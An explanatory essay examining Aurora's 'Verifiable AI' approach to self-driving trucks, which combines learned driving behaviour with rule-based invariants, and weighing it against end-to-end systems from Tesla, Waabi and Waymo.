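# Chris Urmson and Aurora on verifiable AI for self-driving trucks

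## What Urmson means by verifiable AI

Verifiable AI is the name Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, uses for its way of building a driving system. The software learns most of its behaviour from skilled human drivers. It must also obey fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights, and engineers can check some of the conclusions it reaches about the road before it acts. Chris Urmson, Aurora's co-founder and chief executive, proposed the idea in June 2024 as an alternative to end-to-end driving, in which one neural network (a program trained on data rather than written by hand) turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The industry was still split two years later. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing end-to-end systems, while the robotaxi company Waymo opposes relying on them alone.

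Urmson has worked on driverless vehicles for more than twenty years. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he became director of technology for the university's entries in the DARPA challenges, the US Defense Department's robot-vehicle races. According to *Driven*, a profile by Aurora investor Index Ventures, the team's converted Humvee went farther than any other entrant in the first race, in 2004, but got stuck soon after the seven-mile mark of a 142-mile desert course. The team came second in 2005 and won in 2007, when the vehicles had to handle traffic and follow road rules on a disused air base. Urmson then helped found and lead Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, and stayed until 2016. In early 2017, as Urmson (2023) told a congressional subcommittee, he co-founded Aurora with Drew Bagnell, who had worked on self-driving at Uber, and Sterling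 Anderson, who had led Tesla's Autopilot programme. Their product, the Aurora Driver, consists of software, sensors and a computer installed in other manufacturers' trucks.

### Rules, learning and two meanings of "end-to-end"

In rule-based driving, engineers write rules for the vehicle, such as to change lanes if the gap in the next lane exceeds a certain length and nothing is alongside. Anyone can read the rule and test whether the vehicle obeys it. In learned driving, engineers train a model on examples until its output resembles them. The model can then handle situations that no engineer thought to describe, but when it does something odd, engineers cannot trace the behavior to a specific line of code.

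Hardly anyone now builds a self-driving system wholly from rules. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast from the venture firm Sequoia Capital, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said of his competitors that anyone "worth a grain of salt" uses deep learning in various parts of the system. The companies differ in how they fit the parts together. In a conventional system, one component finds the other vehicles, the next forecasts where they will go, and another chooses a manoeuvre. Each may contain its own trained model. Wayve replaces this chain of components with one network.

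Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, describes an "end-to-end" system in the strict sense as a learned model with "undifferentiated internals" that outputs commands to the vehicle. He gives the example of a vehicle that fails to move off at a green light. The software may have missed the light, misread its colour, or expected an oncoming car to run a red light. Because the model has no separate parts to examine, engineers can only look for more training data, retrain it and hope that this fixes the problem.

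Bagnell's footnotes give a looser sense, which some researchers prefer. In this sense, the system keeps separate parts with separate jobs, and only the training joins them. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to an error and so which way to adjust it. If gradients can be calculated without a break from the final driving command back to the sensor data, training on a badly timed lane change can correct both the component that detected the other car and the one that triggered the move.

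The difference matters for Urmson's argument because a system with distinct parts may still contain a component that outputs the colour of the traffic light, and an engineer can check that output whether or not the parts learned together. A single undivided model has no such component. The complaint that nobody can check an end-to-end system therefore applies mainly to undivided models, and a company may honestly advertise end-to-end AI without building one. Bagnell adds that Aurora built, fielded and "extensively tested" undivided systems, and drew on that experience in designing the Aurora Driver. Aurora chose a different method, but he reports no test results that show how far short the undivided systems fell.

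### The argument of June 2024

Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, a post on the company's blog, first argues that rules alone are not enough, using the example of a lane change on a freeway. A rule can allow the change when the next lane is empty and forbid it when another vehicle is alongside. The decision is harder when the opening is so small that moving over would cut into the space another driver is keeping ahead. It then depends on whether that driver has slowed slightly to make room or for some unrelated reason, and whether the exit is close enough to justify a firmer move than usual. An engineer could pick a threshold for each of these, but the right threshold for one depends on the others, and Urmson concludes that no simple set of requirements can express the correct decision. Developers of end-to-end systems would agree up to this point but dispute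 the next step in the argument.

A model trained to reproduce human driving also learns drivers' bad habits. Urmson's example is rolling through stop signs, which human drivers commonly do. Aurora trains on expert drivers, which should reduce this problem, but even experts lack experience with some situations. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, gives the example of traffic coming the wrong way down an interstate. Most experts have never encountered this, so the model may have no expert example to learn from, and any example it does have may be wrong.

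Suppose a developer finds the stop-sign fault in a pure end-to-end system. The quick fix is to add code after the network that forces a full stop. Then another fault turns up and needs more code. Urmson calls this "a game of whack-a-mole" and expects it to end in software that nobody can maintain.

Urmson's solution relies on driving, unlike conversation, being governed by written law. Aurora encodes the definite parts of that law, such as stopping at a red light, as invariants, a computer science term for properties that hold at every step while a program runs. Where the law is vague or silent, the system relies on expert driving. For example, the Texas traffic code doesn't specify how quickly a driver should slow down after another car cuts in. Since the rules of the road differ little across the United States, Urmson expects the same system to extend to new places without much rewriting.

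Invariants and the patches that Urmson dislikes are both rules that an engineer wrote by hand, and both make the truck stop at the stop sign. Urmson's distinction is that Aurora takes its rules from the law in advance and designs the system around them, while the developer in his story waits for a fault and then patches it. That seems a real advantage for faults that break a clear law, but it helps much less with other faults. A truck that hesitates at a merge or brakes too hard when a car cuts in may break no rule at all, and Aurora will presumably find such behaviour one case at a time, as everyone else does. Urmson's wording leaves room for this, since he says invariants spare Aurora "much of" the whack-a-mole work.

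Even the definite rules have exceptions, which the encoded versions must include. For example, a police officer can wave traffic through a red light. A rule about red lights also depends on what the software detects. If the software mistakes a red light for green, the truck can run the light without violating its invariant. Aurora therefore pairs its rules with internal predictions, such as "the light is red", that engineers can test separately.

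### "Alignment" on the road

Urmson calls the whole problem alignment, by which he means getting a system to do a useful job while respecting its developer's values. Bagnell defines it as "the AI does what we want it to do". By this definition, a truck that rolls through stop signs is misaligned because Aurora wants it to stop. Urmson remarks that when the news mentions alignment, the subject is usually how to stop a hypothetical AI from taking over the world. Much alignment research concerns whether an AI system might pursue its own aims and hide them from its testers, but that question does not come up.

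The narrow usage matters for the post's boldest claim, that Verifiable AI "solves the alignment problem for self-driving vehicles". Urmson is claiming that Aurora can make a truck drive as intended. That is a large claim, but nothing in the post suggests that the same method would carry over to a general-purpose system, which he stresses Aurora is not trying to build.

The post uses chatbots as a comparison, partly to show that training alone leaves faults. Urmson mentions the chatbot that told people to put glue on pizza. He also guesses that many chatbots now have a list of sources to exclude, such as Reddit channels full of trolling, which would be the same after-the-fact patching he predicts for cars.

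The stakes also differ. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about pizza, but when a self-driving car veers off the freeway for no reason, there may be no one able to reject the decision before it takes effect. A language model allowed to act without review lacks the same protection, and its problems start to resemble those of the car. Driving still has the advantage of a legal code, which good conversation lacks. In Urmson's account, mistakes on the road are more dangerous than mistakes in a chat window, but some of them are easier to specify in advance.

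Bagnell argues that ChatGPT and Gemini, which people sometimes cite as proof that one large network can do everything, are not single networks. Each sends requests to search engines, runs computer code and may divide the work among several models behind a single interface. His description is accurate, but it gives limited support to invariants because most of those additions extend what a chatbot can do, whereas an invariant restricts what a truck may do.

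### Three claims of different strength

Urmson's post conflates three claims that need quite different evidence. The most modest is that a system with learned behaviour and fixed rules can drive safely and in a way that other road users find natural. To show this, Aurora needs a driving record long enough to compare with that of human truckers, plus tests showing that the invariants hold in situations that make them hard to satisfy. Even an excellent record would reflect the whole operation, including the sensors, the maps and the choice of routes and weather. To show that the mix of rules and learning was responsible, Aurora would need a more specific experiment, such as running the same software in simulation with the invariants switched off and publishing the difference. Using the label consistently would also help. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) uses "Verifiable AI" in describing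 cloud software that automates map-making, a very different task from making a truck stop at red lights.

Urmson makes a much stronger claim when he calls this "the only safe and viable approach for self-driving technology". Aurora's own record, however good, cannot prove this, because proving it requires a reason to think that every alternative must fail. A single pure end-to-end system with a strong driverless record would refute it.

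The best outside support comes from Waymo, whose executive Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios in August 2026 that a purely end-to-end design falls short of the company's "safety bar" once the fleet is as large as Waymo's. This deserves some weight because Waymo has tried the tools and has a lot at stake. But Waymo is describing its own attempts, it competes with the firms it criticises, and its claim is about what such systems can do at present. It is also not fully independent of Urmson, who helped lead the project it grew out of.

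The word "approach" is also ambiguous, as the example of Waymo shows. Its robotaxis carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week, according to Index Ventures, so Waymo already looks like a counterexample if "this approach" means Aurora's particular design. Waymo fits the claim if the phrase means any sensible combination of learning and safeguards, but the claim then excludes only the purest end-to-end systems and gives little reason to favour Aurora over its other rivals.

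Urmson's co-founders made a weaker case in the same series of posts. In *The Future of AI in Self-Driving*, Anderson (2024) claimed that Verifiable AI is more effective than rules, but only that it is more efficient than an "end-to-end monolith". A less efficient monolith may still drive safely. Bagnell grants that with unlimited data and computing power, a general learner should in principle be able to learn any concept without built-in structure. He argues that structure cuts the data needed for training and checking by an exponential factor. If he is right, the undivided model may be hopeless in practice for years, but that depends on how fast data and computing grow, so "only" is too strong. The word "viable" depends on Urmson's prediction that the public and regulators will refuse a system whose alignment its developer cannot demonstrate, which will be tested by what regulators permit.

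Urmson also predicts that any competitor's system sold as end-to-end "isn't, or won't be, in practice", because its developers will have to add rules to make it behave. Checking this requires inspecting other companies' software for hand-written code that overrides the network, which outsiders can rarely do. It also requires deciding how much rule-based code disqualifies a system. A speed limiter or an emergency brake that works independently of the network is a kind of fixed rule, and if that is enough, the prediction is true almost by definition, but it is risky and interesting if disqualification takes a whole layer of traffic law.

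Without a threshold, the prediction also makes it harder to disprove the claim that Aurora's approach is the only safe one. If a rival's end-to-end trucks built up a good safety record, Urmson could reply that they must contain rules somewhere and so were never end-to-end. He would need to say beforehand how much hand-written code a system can contain and still count as end-to-end, and he doesn't do so in the post.

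## How the Aurora Driver combines learned models with fixed rules

Aurora combines learned behaviour and fixed rules in what Bagnell calls a proposer-ranker architecture. One part of the software proposes many ways of driving the next few seconds, another part scores them, and the truck begins to follow the proposal with the highest score. The software repeats this many times a second with new sensor data.

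### One decision at a red light

Suppose a truck is nearing a junction as the light turns red. It senses the scene with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). According to Anderson, the Aurora Driver gives less weight to a camera whose readings are unreliable, and uses the remaining sensors if one is damaged or obscured. It also relies on its sensors when the road looks different from its map. But radar and lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so the cameras have little backup for identifying it.

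Trained models turn the sensor data into internal predictions, for example that there is a signal ahead, that it is red, and that a pedestrian is approaching the far crosswalk. The proposer then generates only manoeuvres that the truck can physically perform with its steering, throttle and brakes. Bagnell compares this to considering only grammatical answers to a question.

He cites a patent, US11561548, as an example of such a design. Patent Leaderboard's *Daoyuan Jia*, a page on one of the inventors, dates the patent to January 2023, but Global Patent Index (2023) traces a European filing of the same name to September 2020, so the method is fairly old. A later application under that name, *Systems and Methods for Generating Basis Paths for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2023), sets out the steps. The software draws several basic paths, for instance to different points in the next lane.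 It shifts each path sideways by various amounts and pairs each shifted path with various speed profiles, so ten paths, ten shifts and ten profiles would give 1,000 candidates.

The application also gives example limits on the basic paths: 40 metres per second for speed, 1.4 m/s² for acceleration and 0.9 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A path that joins the next lane only five metres ahead would need an acceleration of 2 m/s², so the software excludes it.

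Some requirements are too complicated to build into the proposals. Bagnell says generative models have difficulty satisfying constraints, as when image generators draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. Aurora therefore enforces the more complicated requirements when ranking the proposals. One is that the truck must not avoid an expected collision by causing another.

The number of options can grow quickly. Aurora Operations' *Multistage autonomous vehicle motion planning*, a patent granted in October 2023 with Bagnell among its inventors, has an example with five cars, five pedestrians and one traffic light. If the truck can yield or not yield to each, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 strategies. If the pedestrians are walking in a tight group, the truck in effect yields to all of them or none, and the number falls to 2⁷ = 128. In this version, the software first picks out the promising strategies,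 then works out an exact path and speed for each.

A more recent filing, Aurora Operations' *Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2025), uses more machine learning. The proposer and the ranker are both trained models that share an underlying architecture. The proposer also forecasts what other road users will do, and the ranker receives those forecasts along with the candidate manoeuvres.

The truck follows the chosen manoeuvre only briefly. The basic-path application mentions plans eight seconds long. If the software made a new plan ten times a second, the truck would carry out only the first tenth of a second of each, and a mistake in one plan might not recur in the next.

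### How the ranking learns from people

Aurora mostly infers from skilled drivers, rather than having engineers specify, values such as how much a smooth stop is worth compared with a short delay. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward, a number that measures how good a result is, and the software searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it.

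Many different rewards can explain the same recording. The maximum-entropy version of the method, which Bagnell names among Aurora's core techniques, deals with this by assuming as little as possible about the drivers beyond what the recordings show. In this model, drivers usually pick good options and occasionally pick worse ones, and the probability that an expert would choose a proposal is proportional to exp(reward). For a set of n proposals with rewards r₁ to rₙ:

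P(proposal i) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(rₙ)]

The following example uses invented rewards for the truck at the red light. The last column shows the probabilities if a rule removes the proposal to drive through.

| Proposal | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability | Probability after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake smoothly and stop at the line | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Brake late and hard | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
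| Drive through the red light | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.55 | – |

Without the rule, the truck would run the light, because the software follows the top-ranked proposal. A model might learn to rank running the light first if its training data contained many drivers who hurried through just after the light changed. With the rule, the software chooses the smooth stop. The rule doesn't change the learned preference between the two ways of stopping, so the smooth stop is still about 2.7 times as likely as the hard one.

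Training adjusts the rewards. Suppose a recording shows an expert stopping smoothly at this light. The model gave that choice a probability of only 0.33, so training raises its reward and lowers the rewards of the other two choices, each in proportion to its probability. Driving through had a probability of 0.55, so its reward falls more. Since the model calculates rewards from the scene and the manoeuvre, the correction also affects its scores at similar junctions. Learning to Search (LEARCH), the other technique Bagnell names, uses costs instead of rewards. It repeatedly compares the planner's choice with the expert's and lowers the cost of the expert's route.

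Where expert recordings are missing or uninformative, Aurora's staff label simulated situations. A label may record only that manoeuvre A is better than manoeuvre B. In the usual mathematical treatment, the same formula applies to the pair, so if A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 1.0, a labeller should prefer A about 73% of the time. Chatbot developers use a similar technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bagnell says the earliest form of that technique taught machines to choose routes over rough terrain.

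Preferences help with rare events like wrong-way traffic. The labellers have probably never faced those events either, but they have time to think and can see how each choice would turn out in the simulation. Bagnell stresses the quality of this data, writing in his post on transparency that the biggest improvements in the Aurora Driver have more often come from better data than from cleverer learning techniques.

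He also writes that the truck is "primarily aligned by data-driven techniques", because he wants it to be predictable to other road users and not "robotically" bound to inflexible rules. This affects what "verifiable" can mean, since an engineer can check a stop at a red light against a written rule but may have only a learned score for the timing of a merge or the gap behind another truck. The engineer has to test that score on many examples, much as a developer of an end-to-end system would. Some of the tests may also be learned, as Aurora has applied for a patent on a *Learned Validation Metric for Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Performance*.

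### Absolute bars or large penalties

In the table, the rule deletes the proposal to run the light. A rule could instead keep the proposal and subtract a penalty from its reward. A penalty of 5 would lower the reward to −2.5 and the proposal's probability to under 0.01, so the truck would stop either way.

A penalty and an absolute bar give different results when the alternatives are bad. Suppose the road is icy, another truck is close behind, and the two ways of stopping score −4 and −6. Driving through, at −2.5, now wins despite the penalty. With an absolute bar, the truck would stop and might get hit from behind. It isn't obvious which is better. A bar has the further problem that the software needs a separate instruction for cases where every proposal breaks some rule.

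Bagnell doesn't say in his posts whether Aurora enforces its invariants as absolute bars or as penalties. The word "invariant" suggests an absolute bar, but he puts the invariants in the ranking, which works by scores, and a penalty would fit naturally there. The patents describe both methods. In the one on multistage planning, Aurora Operations mentions a penalty for ignoring a red signal "so high as to dominate the cost determination". It also mentions yes-or-no costs, the removal of unworkable strategies, and a final check of the selected manoeuvre against constraints before the truck carries it out. In *Systems and Methods for Generating Basis Paths for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, crossing a lane boundary adds a penalty, while a path that exceeds the acceleration limit is excluded in one passage and only penalised in another. Patents are written to cover many possible versions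 of an invention, so these don't establish which method the trucks use.

The multistage patent suggests that a red-light penalty would have to work almost like a ban. Because the penalty outweighs everything else, the software can treat all strategies that run the light as equivalent, whether or not they yield to a pedestrian beyond it. This saves computing time and does no harm as long as the truck never picks one of them. If it ever had to, the software might already have stopped distinguishing the strategies that yield from those that don't. The shortcut is optional, since another example in the same patent keeps the two apart.

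Bagnell adds that the software maintains an invariant "inductively", or step by step. If the truck is on the roadway now, and every manoeuvre it may choose keeps it there until the next decision, it stays on the roadway for the whole trip. This works only if each decision also leaves a permitted option for the next one. A truck at 65 miles an hour braking at 3 m/s² needs about 140 metres to stop, so a rule that applies only once the light is red may take effect too late. The software has to slow the truck early enough, or treat the yellow light as part of the rule.

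### Finding the fault at a green light

The main argument for internal predictions is that they help engineers find the cause of a failure. When a truck fails to move off at a green light, Bagnell wants engineers to check the possible causes in turn, from a missed signal to a wrong forecast of other traffic. If the software made none of these errors, the fault probably lies in its choice of manoeuvre.

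Suppose the records show that the software detected the light and classified it as green, but predicted that an approaching car would run its own red light. The engineers can then collect examples of cars that approached fast and stopped, retrain the forecasting model on them, and test it on examples not used in training. They can also replay the scene with the correct forecast entered by hand. If the truck then moves off, they have found the cause. Bagnell also wants them to ask how the fault got past earlier tests.

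Engineers still fix the problem by adding data and retraining, as they would with a pure end-to-end system, but they know which data to look for and have a narrower test of whether the retraining worked. That seems a real gain, although Bagnell gives no figures for how much time it saves or how often the first diagnosis is correct.

He also concedes in a footnote that this inspection has a limit. A person can say "I thought the light was red" without being able to explain why, and he expects the same of statistical models. So the engineers may learn that the forecast was wrong without learning what in the scene caused the error.

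In the same footnote, Bagnell acknowledges that internal predictions may be either explicit, such as a recorded value of "green", or embeddings, which are lists of numbers inside a network that carry the same information. He calls the choice an important implementation detail. It could matter a great deal for checking the system, because an engineer can compare "green" with a photograph but would need another tool to translate an embedding, and that tool could also be wrong. A written rule about green lights would need the same translation.

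### Does checking the parts need exponentially less data?

Bagnell argues that engineers need exponentially less data because they can check each internal prediction separately. To test whether the software reads traffic lights correctly, for example, they don't have to try every colour with every possible arrangement of other vehicles.

If five predictions each have ten kinds of case to cover, checking them one at a time takes 50 checks (5 × 10), while checking every combination takes 100,000 (10⁵). A sixth prediction would add ten separate checks but multiply the combinations by ten, so the number of combinations does grow exponentially.

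The full saving requires errors in each prediction to be unrelated to the other predictions, but on the road they are often related. Low sun can hide both the colour of a light and the brake lights of the car in front. A tall trailer can block the signal, so the reading of the light also depends on where other vehicles are. Checking every pair of predictions together would take 1,000 checks (ten pairs with 100 combinations each), which is still far fewer than 100,000 but 20 times the original 50.

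Checking predictions separately also leaves the decision untested. The ranker takes all the predictions at once, and it can choose badly even when every one is correct. Bagnell includes this possibility in his list of causes at the green light. Testing the ranker means testing combinations of predictions, at least the common and the dangerous ones.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to end-to-end developers, who wouldn't try all 100,000 combinations either. They could sample typical situations and estimate a failure rate. To be 95% confident that failures occur in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, a tester needs roughly 300,000 independent trials without a failure, however many combinations exist. The same number applies to a model that only reads traffic lights. Aurora's advantage is that trials of such a model are easy to run, since engineers can use stored images. A trial of the whole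 system needs a road or a simulator, because the truck's actions change what happens next. So the claim that Aurora's approach greatly reduces testing effort is plausible for perception and weaker for decisions. Bagnell doesn't measure the reduction for either.

### Rules depend on what the software perceives

Bagnell notes that engineers can write a rule against leaving the roadway only if the system has a meaningful notion of the roadway. He gives this as a reason for internal predictions, but this dependence is also the main limit on what the rules can guarantee.

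Suppose, for illustration, that the software misreads one red light in 100,000 as green, and a fleet meets 4,000 red lights a day. The fleet will then run a red light about once every 25 days, even if the code always obeys the rule to stop at red lights. Proving that the code obeys the rule would not reduce these errors. Better perception would, and Aurora depends on training data and statistics to improve it, as any other developer does.

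The error rate in this example applies to a whole approach to a junction, during which the software examines the light many times. A single bad image should do little damage, but glare or a dirty lens that spoils one image will probably spoil the next hundred. Other clues, such as cross traffic that keeps moving, can help. Engineers can also make the software treat any doubtful light as red, so that trucks would run fewer red lights but stop at more green ones.

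Misreadings of this kind are hard to find afterwards. The truck's own records show a green light and a rule obeyed, so a search for broken rules would miss them. One tool that might catch them is the offline version of the driving software that Aurora uses to label its recordings. It can use later moments to interpret earlier ones, and human experts check the results. If cross traffic enters the junction a second after the truck has gone through, the offline version has evidence that the truck lacked when it made the decision.

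## The dispute with Tesla, Waabi and others over end-to-end driving

In a June 2024 post, Urmson described developers of pure end-to-end systems as naive, without naming any rivals. In FreightWaves' *Dueling approaches to AI in autonomous trucking*, Alan Adler wrote that Urmson "may as well have" called out Waabi, a Toronto company that also develops self-driving trucks, and grouped Tesla and London-based Wayve with Waabi. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argued for end-to-end AI five days after Urmson's post, while announcing $200 million of new funding. She had been chief scientist of Uber's self-driving division when Uber sold it to Aurora, though she and Urmson never worked together directly.

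Bagnell traces end-to-end driving back at least 35 years, to the work of the roboticist Dean Pomerleau. Tesla's use of an end-to-end network in its customers' cars was new in 2024.

### Tesla's single network

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software, and in customers' cars the person at the wheel remains legally responsible. Tesla released version 12 early in 2024. According to the release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. The change applied only to city streets, and Tesla kept hand-written commands for highways until the end of September 2024 (Fortune, 2025). FSD therefore still combined a neural network with hand-written commands when Urmson published his post.

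InsideEVs described a public drive on which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had demonstrated an early build of the software. Musk stressed that no line of code defined a roundabout, and the car handled one properly, waiting for two other cars to pass. At a stop sign, it slowed but rolled over the painted marker without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people come to a full stop.

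Urmson chose this same fault as his example of a bad habit learned from people. If Elluswamy's figure is right, a million clips of cars at stop signs contain about 5,000 full stops, and a developer could train the network on those alone, a remedy Urmson doesn't discuss. That is cleaner than patching the fault with code added after the network, which Urmson compares to whack-a-mole. But the developer still has to notice each bad habit first, and can't be sure that the retrained network will stop every time. An invariant offers more certainty, provided the software detects the sign.

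Tesla's Elluswamy told a conference in 2025 that the company used to prefer a modular design "because it was so much easier to debug", but found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In saying that modular designs are easier to debug, Elluswamy concedes Bagnell's main argument for internal predictions. His objection about codifying values resembles Urmson's own point about lane changes, but it applies to values that engineers write down. Aurora's system learns most of its values from expert drivers, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to Aurora.

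In April 2021, Urmson told Bloomberg that Musk's promised robotaxis were "just not going to happen". He said Tesla's work was technically very impressive, "but we were doing better in 2010". He must have meant Google's project, because Aurora didn't exist until 2017, although Loveday (2021) took "we" to mean Aurora in *Aurora CEO Impressed With Tesla FSD, But Says Aurora Is Way Ahead*. Urmson made the remark almost three years before version 12, so it can't be a judgement on the single network.

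Tesla has kept end-to-end learning at the core of later versions of its software, including v14 and v15, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. It also runs a small Robotaxi service, which began in Austin with human safety monitors in the cars. In July 2026, a year into the programme, Tesla confirmed a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles, while Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week. Serious crashes are so rare that 380,000 miles is far too few to refute Urmson's claim that Aurora's approach is the only safe one. Tesla's slow progress is also only weak evidence for the claim, because its reliance on cameras alone, without lidar or radar, could explain that progress as well as end-to-end learning could.

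### Waabi and situations nobody has seen

Urtasun's main argument is that Waabi's system generalises. She wrote in June 2024 that it could handle any situation on the road, "including those it has never seen before". If that is true, it weakens the case for Aurora's design, which uses rules that engineers write for situations they can foresee and examples from expert drivers of situations they have met. A truck that reasons well about new situations needs fewer of both.

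The public evidence for the claim is thin. Urtasun has said that the system handled rain flawlessly the first time it encountered it on the road, with no training on wet conditions, according to Highways News' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation*. In June 2026 Waabi said it had moved its software to a new Volvo truck without retraining or additional data, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Waabi, Volvo Claim Breakthrough in Scaling Autonomous Trucking*. Both accounts come from the company, and both tests seem fairly mild, since rain and a different truck leave the road layout and other drivers' behaviour mostly unchanged.

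A harder test would be to remove one kind of event, such as traffic coming the wrong way, from all the training data and then count how often the system fails in thousands of simulated versions of that event. Waabi is well placed to run this test because it has built its development around a simulator, and FreightWaves reports that the company offers regulators access to the simulator.

Waabi's design is also less purely end-to-end than the 2024 argument suggested. In 2021 Urtasun told Autonomous Vehicle International that the "black box" approach was not explainable or verifiable and could not generalise to unseen scenarios. On its website, Waabi describes its software as modular and says its "intermediate interpretable representations" let engineers trace each decision. By October 2025 Urtasun was calling it "verifiable end-to-end AI", in a statement quoted in BetaKit's *Waabi's self-driving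 system now powers Volvo's new autonomous truck*. She and Urmson therefore both object to black boxes, and Waabi is end-to-end only in the looser sense that distinct parts learn together. Its interpretable representations serve roughly the same purpose as Aurora's internal predictions. They don't by themselves make a truck stop at a red light, and the remaining disagreement seems to be over whether engineers should write that rule into the software or rely on training and testing.

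Waabi's road record can't settle the dispute yet. In 2024 the company expected to launch driverless trucks in 2025. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) describes running trucks with nobody aboard in October 2025, but on a closed course in Phoenix. In October 2026 its trucks began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston for a commercial customer, with an observer in the driver's seat, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). On December 2 Waabi announced that it was also delivering materials to a data centre site in West Texas. BetaKit's *Waabi's autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas* (2026) doesn't mention whether anyone is in the trucks on those deliveries.

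Waabi attributes its delay to the truck rather than the software. Its chief operating officer, Lior Ron, said in September 2026 that the system was ready "today" but that Volvo still had to validate the vehicle, with deployment in Texas to follow by early 2027, according to BetaKit's *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (2026). If Ron is right, the delay is little evidence for or against end-to-end learning. Volvo also builds trucks for Aurora and works closely with both companies, so it has not chosen between them.

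### What the bitter lesson leaves open

Tesla and Wayve expect to win because of the "bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods which learn from more data and computing power keep overtaking those systems. Urmson agrees, and wrote in Aurora's June 2024 post that "data-centric AI systems will outperform hand-engineered systems as computation becomes more available", but he added that the need to verify and constrain AI remains.

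Those two statements are compatible because the lesson concerns average performance. A chess program can blunder once in a thousand games and still be excellent, but a truck that runs one red light in a thousand is unusable. An invariant only rules out a few actions, so the system can still learn to drive well.

The lesson applies more strongly to internal predictions. Suppose the part that chooses the manoeuvre receives only a list that engineers drew up, with the position and speed of each road user and the colour of each light. A pedestrian's glance over the shoulder is not on the list, so it can't affect the decision. More training data can't restore information that the design discards, so a network without the list should do better once it has enough data. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, similarly told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list a set of variables sufficient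 for good driving.

Developers can get around this by passing along embeddings with the readable predictions, so that the glance isn't lost. But the decision may then depend on numbers that nobody can read, and the readable predictions may have little effect on it. This seems to be the main trade-off between the two camps, and one of Urmson's more recent arguments bears directly on it.

### Explanations after the fact

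In May 2026, TechCrunch's Equity podcast released a conversation with Urmson, recorded at the HumanX conference in San Francisco. According to the episode description, *Aurora's Chris Urmson on why self-driving trucks are finally ready* (2026), he regards end-to-end systems as a liability when lives are at stake. According to an unofficial summary of the episode, he argued more specifically that models that reason in words can produce explanations afterwards that don't reflect how they reached a decision. The summary is not a transcript, so the wording may not be his.

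Suppose a car slows down near a cyclist and its screen shows "slowing for cyclist". The network may have reacted to a shadow on the road and still produced that caption, because cars in its training data that slow near cyclists usually do so for the cyclist. An engineer who believes the caption will collect more clips of cyclists and won't fix the reaction to shadows.

A fairly simple way to test the explanation is to erase the cyclist from the recorded scene and run the software again. If the car still slows, the explanation was wrong. Any developer with a good simulator can run this test, including one with a pure end-to-end system. Urmson's argument is therefore a sound reason not to trust a model's account of itself, but a weaker reason to reject the model.

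Aurora's internal predictions have an advantage here if they come before the decision and feed into it. An engineer can change "green" to "red" in the record and see whether the truck stops. This test works when the software that picks the manoeuvre uses the recorded value. If it uses an embedding instead, as Bagnell's description allows, the word "green" on the engineer's screen could be as misleading as the caption about the cyclist.

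Other researchers are trying to make undivided networks understandable. Motional, a self-driving car company, and researchers at MIT have proposed a "Concept-Wrapper Network", which translates a driving system's internal logic into concepts that people recognise. These translations would have to pass the same erase-and-rerun test, but if they prove reliable, engineers could inspect a network without first dividing it into parts, and Aurora's approach would lose some of its appeal.

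### Waymo's testimony

Among the large developers, Waymo comes closest to Urmson's position. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes the design of its system. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects quickly. A second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this component can prompt the car to turn round even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car.

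Waymo trains all three together, so its system is also end-to-end in the looser sense. The system also produces readable objects and road features. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks one, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

Waymo has published one experiment that bears on its claim that pure end-to-end systems miss its safety bar. Its researchers reported that EMMA, a research model built on Gemini that turned camera data directly into driving outputs, was poor at spatial reasoning and took a lot of computation to run. Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

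EMMA is weak evidence against Tesla or Waabi, though. It was slow because it was built on a large language model, and a network built only for driving need not be. Thirumalai, the Waymo executive who made the claim to Axios, gave no failure rates for the pure systems Waymo tried and didn't say what safety bar they had to meet. A comparison of simulated crashes per million miles with and without the validation layer would be far more persuasive. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour Waymo.

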